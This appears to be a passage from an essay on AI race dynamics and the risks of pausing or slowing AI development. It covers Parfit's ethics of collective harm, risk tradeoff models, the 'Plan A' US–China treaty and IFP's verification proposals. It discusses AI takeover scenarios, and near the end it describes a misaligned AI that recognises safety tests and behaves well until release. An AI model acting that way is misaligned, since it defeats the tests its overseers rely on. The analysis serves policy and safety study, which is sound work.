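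Parfit also considers harm that several people cause together. If two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither makes any difference, because the other's bullet would have been enough. Parfit looks for the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here that group is both gunmen, so both act wrongly. Likewise, if four companies race and any one of them would have caused the catastrophe alone, none can excuse itself by saying that the others would have caused it anyway.

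The same rule gives no clear answer about the careful company that paused. The rival could have prevented the catastrophe by being careful, and the company could have prevented it by staying ahead. Each is therefore a smallest group of one, and Parfit grants that his rule needs an addition when there is more than one smallest group. To blame the rival alone, we have to judge that launching an unsafe AI is wrong and that pausing isn't. Nearly everyone would agree, but that is a moral judgement rather than a causal one.

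### When each does best and all do worse

Parfit was especially interested in cases where nobody makes a mistake and everyone still loses. He calls a theory about what people should do "directly collectively self-defeating" if everyone in a group follows it successfully and, as a result, each achieves the theory's aims less well than if none had. Self-interest often fails this way. If every fisherman takes as many fish as he can, each may end up with fewer fish than if they had all held back.

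The failure arises because the fishermen have different aims, since each wants a large catch for himself. Parfit argues that it cannot arise in the same way among people with one common aim, such as humanity's survival, because if together they achieve that aim as well as possible, none of them could have done better by acting differently. Budolfson (2024) disputes the general lesson in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity*, arguing that morality can sometimes defeat itself too. AI companies have a simpler problem, because each wants humanity to survive but also wants to win.

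Even people with a common aim can get stuck. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. One of them thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if both hold back. Suppose it is also sure of winning any race it enters. It then faces these risks of extinction:

| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
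| The country rushes | 50% | 50% |
| The country holds back | 60% | 10% |

Rushing is safer if the rival rushes, and holding back is much safer if the rival holds back. If the country cares only about survival, it should hold back unless it thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to rush. The threshold is lower for a country that also wants to be in charge. If it values a world it leads at 100, a shared world at 75, a world its rival leads at 50 and extinction at 0, it should rush once it thinks the rival is more than about 37% likely to rush. If two such countries each thought the other was 50% likely to rush, both would rush, although both would have preferred that neither did.

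Carlsmith concludes that assuming the other side will race can make that assumption come true. He also recognises that the example leaves out an actor who thinks the danger is imaginary. That actor would rush whatever the others did and would not sign an agreement to slow down.

Parfit considers a rule that tells each person to do what would be best if everybody did it, and warns that some versions ignore what others will really do, "in ways that may be disastrous". A company that stopped for ten years because it would be best if all companies stopped could be following such a rule. But Parfit also denies that people have done their duty just by making the best of what others do. He says they should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and should persuade the group to do it if they can. A company that is right to keep going because its rivals won't stop may therefore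 still be wrong not to make a serious attempt to change their minds.

One of Parfit's solutions is a conditional promise, in which each person agrees to hold back if everyone else does. Hassabis and Amodei said in January 2026 that they would accept roughly this arrangement. Parfit notes that such promises work only among people who trust each other, and that unanimity is hard to get in a large group. There are only a few leading AI companies, so the main obstacle is probably a lack of trust rather than the size of the group.

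### A company, a government and humanity as a whole

Whether the reduction claim is useful depends on who is deciding. One company cannot police the world or impose a lasting ban, and if it delays by a few months, it adds almost nothing to the danger from nuclear weapons or disease. Nearly every catastrophe that its restraint might lead to would involve someone else's incautious AI. The main exception is an obedient AI controlled by a tyrant. So for the company, the reduction claim, reading (b), is close to the truth, even though reading (a), that no path leads from overcaution to existential catastrophe, is false.

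But the company cannot use (b) to justify ignoring its rivals, because it has no power to make them careful. It has to rely on (c), the claim that overcaution can lead to catastrophe but is much less likely to than haste. That claim is plausible if the delay is short or competitors copy it, but doubtful if the company stops for years while much more careless developers pass it. Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone now, partly because some of its rivals say they will continue regardless, but he thinks a time could come when it should leave the race and publish safety research instead.

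Parfit has an example that supports leaving if the company is replaceable. Four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to take the place of any who leaves. One of the four could save ten other people elsewhere, and he should go, because the miners will be rescued without him. Likewise, if an equally careful competitor would take a company's place at the frontier, the company should leave and do whatever useful work nobody else will do. The example doesn't fit if the competitor would be less careful.

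A government has more power than a single company because it can legally require all the companies in its country to be equally cautious, so none of them has to worry about a careless domestic rival. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws for this reason. A government also has fewer excuses. Glover's replaceable scientist is a poor model for it, since no other government will regulate its companies if it doesn't. Williams's concern for clean hands also carries less weight for officials, whose job is to protect other people. Like the decorator, they have a duty to guard against wrongdoers, and they could not defend a moratorium that led to foreign domination by blaming the foreigners.

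For a government, both (a) and (b) fail. Its moratorium could let a tyrant obtain obedient AI, or could become a ban that outlasts its purpose. Only (c) might hold, depending on how long the moratorium lasts and how likely losing control of AI is compared with foreign domination. A government can improve those odds by negotiating. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that states might want to stop developing superintelligence purely out of self-interest. Parfit observed that problems of this kind are harder to solve when no government has authority over the parties, and gave the spread of nuclear weapons as an example. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient today but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

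If all countries acted together and stayed careful, there would be no careless competitor and no rushed restart, which account for nearly every case in which the reduction claim is true. Disease, abuse of power by the enforcers and a ban that never ends would remain, and none of these depends on anyone's incautious AI. For humanity as a whole, then, (b) is false. Reading (c) is strongest for a halt of a few years, because each year adds perhaps a tenth of a percentage point of background risk, while research may reduce the risk from AI by much more. It weakens as the decades pass and the easy discoveries run out. A worldwide agreement would therefore need a workable way to end, because the harm from continuing it too long would be its members' responsibility and not the result of someone else's haste.

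## Which kinds of caution run which of these risks, and how do the two errors compare?

A company that delays a model by three months is very unlikely to start a war or cause a permanent ban on AI. An international treaty might do either, but it could also stop the careless rivals that a company acting alone has to worry about. The table matches the six routes to catastrophe with the three forms of restraint that Bostrom distinguishes, based on his 2026 comparison and the evidence about each route.

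| Route | One developer spends its lead | One government imposes a moratorium | Many countries agree on a prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead passes to careless developers or authoritarian states | The main danger, from rivals at home and abroad | Rivals at home have to stop, but rivals abroad carry on | Small if the important countries join and comply; otherwise the least cooperative ones may take the lead |
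| Computing power accumulates unused | Very little in a few months | Some, over a year or so | A great deal over a decade, unless the agreement limits chips |
| The pause is a waste, or the campaign for it backfires | The company may use up its lead too early | Bad rules and a political backlash are more likely | The same, and countries may refuse to negotiate a second time |
| Other dangers build up during the delay | Almost none | Small over a few years | Larger with each decade |
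| Enforcement leads to tyranny or war | Almost none | Leaders may use a military exemption to gain power at home | Inspectors gain wide powers, and accusations of cheating could lead to war |
| Advanced AI never comes | Almost none, because competitors continue | Low while other countries continue | Highest, because nobody may continue |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it runs so few of these risks. If the evidence of danger is very strong, a competitor that catches up may agree to stop too, perhaps with encouragement from the government. But the pause gets harder to maintain as more companies catch up.

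A national moratorium gives the government more control over who may develop AI. Bostrom thinks this increases the risk of a self-coup, in which leaders already in office seize powers they have no right to. If civilian companies had to stop while military laboratories carried on, a president might soon have better AI than anyone who could resist him.

An international prohibition with no military exemption could reduce that danger. But strict enforcement would leave no country where development could continue, so a ban that had outlived its purpose would be harder to end. If enforcement were loose, development would continue in secret or in countries that refused to join. Stricter inspections would therefore lower one risk but raise the other. A short agreement would lower both but leave less time for safety research.

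### Putting both errors on one scale

In the example from the AI Futures Project, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if AI development proceeds at full speed and around 40% under strict American regulation. Such a takeover would leave humanity powerless and perhaps extinct. The group chose these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain how hard alignment is.

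The 40% applies only if China does not overtake the United States, so it leaves out the main danger of slowing down. The two cases below include that danger. Their inputs are invented, except for the 75% and the 40%, which are themselves only illustrative.

In both cases, a country that slows down has a 20% chance of being overtaken. If that happens, the risk of an AI takeover is as high as it would have been at full speed, because the rival is no more careful than a racing country. Being overtaken also brings a 10% chance of lasting tyranny.

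| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is fairly easy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI takeover at full speed | 75% | 2% |
| Risk if the country slows down and stays ahead | 40% | 1% |
| Gain from slowing down | 35 points | 1 point |
| Part of the gain lost because a rival may overtake | 7 points | 0.2 points |
| Risk of tyranny added | 2 points | 2 points |
| Total risk if the country slows down | 49% | 3.2% |

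When alignment is hard, the dangers of caution cancel about 9 of the 35 points gained by slowing down, and slowing down is still much safer. When alignment is fairly easy, those dangers subtract about 2 points, which is more than slowing down gains, so the country would be safer going at full speed.

More generally, let *q* be the chance of being overtaken, *τ* the chance that being overtaken leads to a lasting tyranny, and Δ the amount by which slowing down would cut the risk from AI if nobody overtook. Slowing down lowers the total risk when

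(1 − *q*)Δ > *qτ*.

With *q* at 20% and *τ* at 10%, slowing down has to cut the risk from AI by at least 2.5 percentage points. If slowing down halved that risk, it would be worthwhile whenever the full-speed risk was above 5%. Five percent is also the median answer in the survey of AI researchers that Bengio cites. On these inputs, a typical researcher would therefore find the choice almost even, while Belrose, who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 1% to 2%, would oppose slowing down.

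People who disagree about China may therefore be disagreeing about how hard alignment is. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Suppose the strongest version of his claim is true, and being overtaken always ends in an existential catastrophe. Slowing down still cuts the total risk from 75% to 52% if alignment is hard, but raises it from 2% to about 21% if alignment is fairly easy.

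The second case probably understates the risk of racing, because it leaves out the chance that racing ends in tyranny. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if a company won the race and kept control of its AI, a tiny group of people, or even one person, might be able to take over the world. If racing carried a 3% chance of such a takeover, and slowing down while staying ahead halved it, the total risk would be 5% for racing and 4.4% for slowing down. Slowing down would then be slightly safer, even though alignment was fairly easy.

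Slowing down for a year also gains little if alignment is so hard that the extra year would only cut the risk of AI takeover from, say, 99% to 98%. Anyone who believes this has little reason to fear being overtaken, but they need the much longer delay that only an international agreement could bring. A national slowdown is most valuable when AI is very dangerous but a year or so of work could make it much safer. If alignment is easier than that, a few months of the leading company's time might be enough, with far fewer side effects.

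The same scale allows a rough comparison between national and international restraint. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% under the international plan his group recommends, 25 points lower than the 40% for national regulation. By Ord's estimate, ten years of background risk would offset about one of those points. The plan would still be safer unless tyranny, war or a collapse of the agreement added more than about 24 points beyond whatever Kokotajlo has already counted. Belrose's estimate of a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny from a successful global pause would exceed that margin. As with alignment, nobody has good evidence for either figure.

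### A slow international race: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the plan Kokotajlo was describing, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI slowly. The plan is meant to avoid several ways an international agreement could go wrong. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked on it, so no single world regulator could be seized or corrupted. Companies would publish all their AI research, which would help dozens of them reach the same level and make it difficult for anyone to gain a monopoly. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI surpassed the best human experts, and use that AI to help solve alignment before building superintelligence in 2040.

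The plan would not bring stagnation in the meantime, since in the story the economy still grows so fast that governments have to limit it to one doubling a year. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other, and that monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. But the pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, so it could become a permanent ban.

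The main objection is that if the agreement collapsed, the delayed takeoff would be much faster. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as when the agreement began, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would therefore last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

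Plan A relies on the United States and China each threatening to destroy the other's new chips if the other cheats. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending them coded messages. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement.

Forethought doubts that a country would carry out this threat. Under Plan A, the same fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other would discourage a country from punishing another for cheating. By 2040 China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States. If the United States cheated and China enforced the agreement, China would be left with a tenth as much as its rival, since each country would keep roughly the chips it had at the start. The two countries would also have to destroy the factories and robots that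 could quickly replace the lost chips, and by then those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. A government might well decide to join the race instead of enforcing the agreement.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman has nearly the opposite worry, that a government would act too readily. Data centres that a rival can easily destroy are tempting targets for a surprise attack, and a country might destroy its rival's during a false alarm because it feared losing its own first. Both worries are reasonable, since the same government could hesitate after a real violation and overreact to an imaginary one.

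The plan also raises a surveillance problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan's chip tracking, which is meant to remove the need for either country to trust the other. That defense is fair for chips, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would also have physical access to most of what people asked AI systems, at a time when almost every business and political campaign relied on them. One of the plan's creators replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private, and that governments would find surveillance easier under the likely alternatives.

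Forethought adds that Plan A would strengthen China by giving it access to American research and far more chips than it has now. Forethought still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination. Plan A's creators put the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%.

### Preparing to slow down without doing it yet

A government that doubts Plan A, or doubts that AI is dangerous enough to need it, could still prepare to slow down. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends 23 measures to give the United States a way to do so. Discussing IFP's proposals in *Import AI 468* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compares the present situation to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal.

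IFP wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would become too dangerous, and at what point. If a company passed that point, the government would encourage it to move its staff and computing power to other work, such as serving customers, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. AI could still advance much faster than it does today. IFP chose measures that would be useful even if the dangers never appeared, and that would not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. It also tried to avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse.

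Many of the measures concern verification, the technology for checking how other companies and countries use their chips. IFP proposes building a data centre whose activities outsiders can check without seeing its secrets. It also suggests a competition in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team that cheats. The competition would reveal weaknesses in the inspections before a real treaty depended on them.

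Preparation could also prevent badly designed restraint. IFP worries that if the public became alarmed before the government had a plan, politicians might turn to crude measures such as banning new data centres. New York has already paused permits for the largest ones, and fourteen states are considering their own moratoriums. Such bans would hold back useful applications of AI along with dangerous research.

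The weakness of IFP's approach is that the means of slowing AI development may not be ready in time. By IFP's own account, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology, while the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could be doing all of their companies' research by 2028. IFP admits that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because inspectors can check that a data centre is switched off much more easily than they can check what it is computing. IFP has also left the most important decision, how much danger is too much, for the government to make later. The 23 preparations cost little, but a government could carry them all out and still fail to slow AI development when it needed to.

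### Letting a system through when it passes

A rule could instead require developers to hold back each system until it passed safety tests. OpenAI did roughly this voluntarily when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A good rule of this kind would delay only dangerous systems, and would be less likely than a simple ban to become permanent because it would set the conditions for resuming development.

Passing a safety test may be only weak evidence that an AI system is safe. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the chance that a system fails a test equals the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. The developers initially consider risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, which gives an average risk of 50%. If they changed nothing between tests, one pass would reduce the average to about 20%, three passes to 9% and ten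 passes to just under 4%.

The developers in Bostrom's model also improve the system between tests, so they do better than this. But Bostrom assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. A misaligned AI that recognised tests and behaved well until its release would pass every time, and the developers would grow more confident even though the risk had not fallen.

The AI Futures Project would therefore rely on people as well as tests. Its preferred rule would give several independent teams of assessors the same access as a company's employees, and have them estimate the chance that the company's work over the coming months would cause an existential catastrophe. Companies would have to keep the estimated risk below a limit, perhaps about 1% a month. The rule would reward them for using safer methods, even very inefficient ones, and would let them move quickly when the danger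 was low.

A monthly limit on risk does not limit the total, however. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month, within the limit, would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months, and 60% if takeoff lasted 30 months. The assessors would therefore have to lower the limit if takeoff lasted longer than they expected.

The more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to make such estimates reliably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, already assesses several companies' risks, but its report gives no numerical estimates. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a government could press them for higher ones to punish a company it disliked. Because the estimates would rest on judgement, cheating would be hard to prove.

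A fixed limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research would be harder to abuse, because it would apply equally to all of them and inspectors could check it more easily. But it would slow safe and dangerous work alike. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with simple limits and moving to risk assessments once there are competent assessors.
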